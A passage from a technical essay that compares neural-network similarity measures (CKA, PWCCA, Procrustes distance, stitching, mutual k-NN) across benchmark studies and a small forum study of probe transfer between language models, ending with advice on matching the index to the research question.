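| PWCCA | 0.78 to 0.95 | 0.42 to 0.91 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.72 to 0.86 | about 0 to 0.99 |

CKA and PWCCA have the same weaknesses here as in BERT, but Procrustes distance no longer looks like a reliable alternative. Stitched accuracy after direct matching is the most consistent measure, though part of its success may come from the experiment's design, because probes and stitched networks both measure classification accuracy on the same images. It also did poorly at finding corresponding layers in different Transformers. A layer can evidently be useful to another network at several depths, so the layer that works best when stitched need not be the one in the same position.

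### Why one direction is not enough

The asymmetry between blocks 1 and 8 has a general explanation. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, start from the fact that a layer may contain information that a given kind of predictor can't extract. The usable information in a layer Z about a task Y is

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

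where H_V(Y) is the lowest prediction loss that any predictor in a family V can reach without seeing the layer, and H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest it can reach using the layer. If V contains only linear predictors, this measures what a linear readout can use. Two layers are functionally similar for a task if neither provides any usable information about it beyond what the other provides. Training a stitching map on the task loss estimates what the source lacks compared with the receiving layer. One therefore needs a second map in the opposite direction to find out what the receiving layer lacks.

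For example, a layer maps its input exactly to its output, but the reverse map may not exist, because the layer may have discarded information.

Almudévar and Ortega define the similarity of two layers as the lower of the two relative accuracies, one in each direction. For blocks 1 and 8 of the ResNet-18, this gives 0.40 instead of 1.00. The definition doesn't remove the problem entirely. Blocks 5 and 7 scored 0.95 in one direction and 0.99 in the other, so they still count as nearly equivalent.

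Part of the reason is that sorting images into ten classes is a coarse task. Almudévar and Ortega prove that layers which are equivalent for a detailed task are also equivalent for any coarser task derived from it. Two layers that support the same predictions about dog breeds also support the same predictions about dogs and cats, but the reverse need not hold. Reconstructing the whole input is the most detailed task, and they define representational similarity as equivalence for that task. Representational similarity in this strict sense guarantees functional similarity, but two layers can be functionally similar without it, because they can discard different details that a task doesn't need. The proofs cover only exact equivalence, so they don't justify treating a CKA of 0.95 as evidence of shared function.

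*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares stitching with CKA on ordinary test images and on images generated so that one network represents them just as it represents the originals. On the generated images, CKA could differ considerably from the functional similarity that stitching measured. The study also notes that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, whereas a stitching score can be read as the share of performance that the stitched network retains.

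### Larger comparisons

*ReSi* tests 24 similarity measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, texts and images. Two of its six tests base the right answer on the networks' outputs, and the other four base it on how the networks were trained or built.

- Accuracy: does similarity fall as the difference in accuracy between two networks grows?
- Outputs: does it fall as their predictions for individual inputs diverge?
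- Label randomization: are networks trained with the same share of random labels more similar to each other than to the rest?
- Shortcuts: can the measure separate networks that relied to different degrees on an artificial clue to the label?
- Augmentation: can it separate networks trained with different amounts of alteration to their inputs?
- Layer order: within one network, does similarity fall as the distance between layers grows?

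No measure ranked first in all three domains. Linear CKA had the best overall rank on language models but came eighth on image networks and eleventh on graph networks. Jaccard similarity, which is closely related to mutual k-NN, ranked first on image networks, and measures based on neighbours also ranked highest on graph networks. Procrustes distance was in the top half in all three domains. Even for a single model, the ranking changed from test to test, as the results for BERT on film reviews show. The three middle tests use a score that reaches 1 when a measure separates the groups perfectly, the others use rank correlations, and higher is better in every test.

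| Test | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.33 | 0.17 |
| Outputs | 0.48 | 0.40 | −0.32 | 0.54 |
| Label randomization | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Augmentation | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Layer order | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

PWCCA ordered BERT's layers perfectly, but its scores did not track the models' predictions. An index can therefore produce a clean diagonal when layers are compared and still be a poor guide to behaviour. For a ResNet-18, PWCCA scored only 0.11 on layer order, compared with 0.87 for CKA and 0.55 for Procrustes distance.

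*ReSi* covers more measures than any earlier benchmark, but it provides little evidence about how they perform on networks of unequal depth. Five of its tests use only the last hidden layer, and the sixth compares layers within one network. None checks whether a measure can find a layer's counterpart in a deeper network.

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared 19 vision models, including convolutional networks and Transformers. They trained a linear readout on each model's activations for 20 datasets. Some datasets altered the images but kept the familiar labels, and others introduced new tasks. For every pair of models, they compared eight similarity measures with ten measures of agreement between the readouts' decisions, such as whether both readouts made mistakes on the same images.

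Linear CKA and Procrustes distance agreed best with behaviour. Linear predictivity, which is common in neuroscience and measures how well a regression on one model's activations predicts the other's, agreed only moderately. A measure based on matching individual neurons was better at separating convolutional networks from Transformers, which suggests that it reflects a model's architecture more than its behaviour. The measures of behaviour also agreed with each other more than the similarity measures did.

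The test on which CKA did well differs from those it failed above. It included untrained models, which CKA and Procrustes distance were particularly good at separating from trained ones. Trained and untrained models also behave very differently, so this contrast could account for much of the agreement between similarity scores and behavior. Deleting small components from one layer, as above, is a smaller change. Bo and colleagues also cite Cloos and colleagues, who optimized artificial data to resemble brain recordings and found that both CKA and linear predictivity could give high scores to data that did not encode the variables needed for the task.

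### Using similarity scores to choose where to join networks

If CKA identifies layers that do the same work, it should be a good guide to where two networks can be connected. *Training-Free Cross-Architecture Merging for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) relies on this assumption in using CKA scores to choose which layers to merge. But Sudakov and colleagues found that weights based on CKA did worse than relative depth, though their weighting rule may have blurred differences between the scores.

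A small study posted on a forum in 2026 also used CKA to choose the layers, then measured what transferred. Its author, an independent researcher new to the field, recorded activations for 10,000 texts at nine evenly spaced relative depths in six language models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families, each with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The study used debiased CKA, so unrelated layers should score about zero.

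| Models compared | Highest CKA | Mean CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and Llama 3B | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2B and Qwen 1.5B | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Three other pairs from different families | 0.18 to 0.21 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

For the pairs from different families, none of 500 random shuffles of the texts produced scores as high as the unshuffled texts did, so the weak similarity was not due to chance. The highest score for the two Llama models came from their first recording points, where little processing has taken place. The author attributes this score to similar token embeddings and a shared tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

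The author then fitted linear maps between layer 18 of Gemma and layer 23 of Qwen, the pair with the highest CKA, and between late layers of the two Llama models. The author used these maps to convert activations from one model and tested a probe trained on the other model on them. With maps fitted on general text, the probe for the Llama pair identified sports articles with 97 percent accuracy, close to the 98.6 percent reached by a probe trained directly on the larger model. For Gemma and Qwen, accuracy was 71 percent on that task, 64 percent at detecting toxic text, and, on film reviews, near the 50 percent expected from guessing.

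The gap was wider when the probe predicted the next token. The Llama pair reached 58.9 percent, compared with 63.4 percent for a probe trained on the larger model. Gemma and Qwen reached 4.9 percent, compared with 75.3 percent, but this test was harsh for them because their own predictions agreed only 10.3 percent of the time on the shared tokens it used. They did better when the probe predicted only the next word's part of speech, reaching 25 to 30 percent, compared with 37.8 percent for a probe trained directly.

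The pair with high CKA transferred well, and the pair with low CKA transferred mostly coarse distinctions. But these are only two pairs, and the Llama models, which had the high score, also share a developer and a tokenizer. The study didn't try joining Gemma and Qwen at other layers, so it can't show whether the layers chosen using CKA were good ones to join. A map between these layers also has about 3.5 million parameters, so it could easily overfit its training texts. This may have happened with sports articles, where a map trained on the task's own data did no better than guessing, while the map trained on general text reached 71 percent. The results are a reason to test transfer directly, but they aren't evidence that small models from different families have little in common.

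### Letting the question choose the index

Every index fails some reasonable test, so I think no index is right for every question. The choice between them need not be arbitrary, though. The tests give different results largely because they check for different properties, and a researcher who knows what the comparison is for usually has reason to prefer one index.

Mean squared CCA directly measures whether a linear readout could recover the same information from two layers, provided there are many more examples than features. Stitching with direct matching, done in both directions, tests whether each layer can be fed into the other network.

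A different question is which layer of an 80-layer model organizes texts most like layer 10 of a 32-layer model. The relative size of the features matters here because it determines which distinctions dominate. Debiased CKA suits this question, and its results on language models in *ReSi* support using it. Because it is sensitive to outliers, one should repeat the comparison without the examples that have the largest activations.

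A third question is whether a new model behind a search engine will retrieve the same documents as the old one. The results depend only on the nearest neighbours, so mutual k-NN, with k set to the number of results shown, measures almost exactly what users would notice.

This reply works only if the researcher chooses the question before seeing the scores. With 24 measures available, a researcher who picks one afterwards can probably find support for either answer. Reporting a second index is a partial safeguard, and a disagreement between the two can also be informative. Layers X and W, for example, have canonical correlations of 1 and a CKA of 0.22, so they hold the same information but weight it differently.
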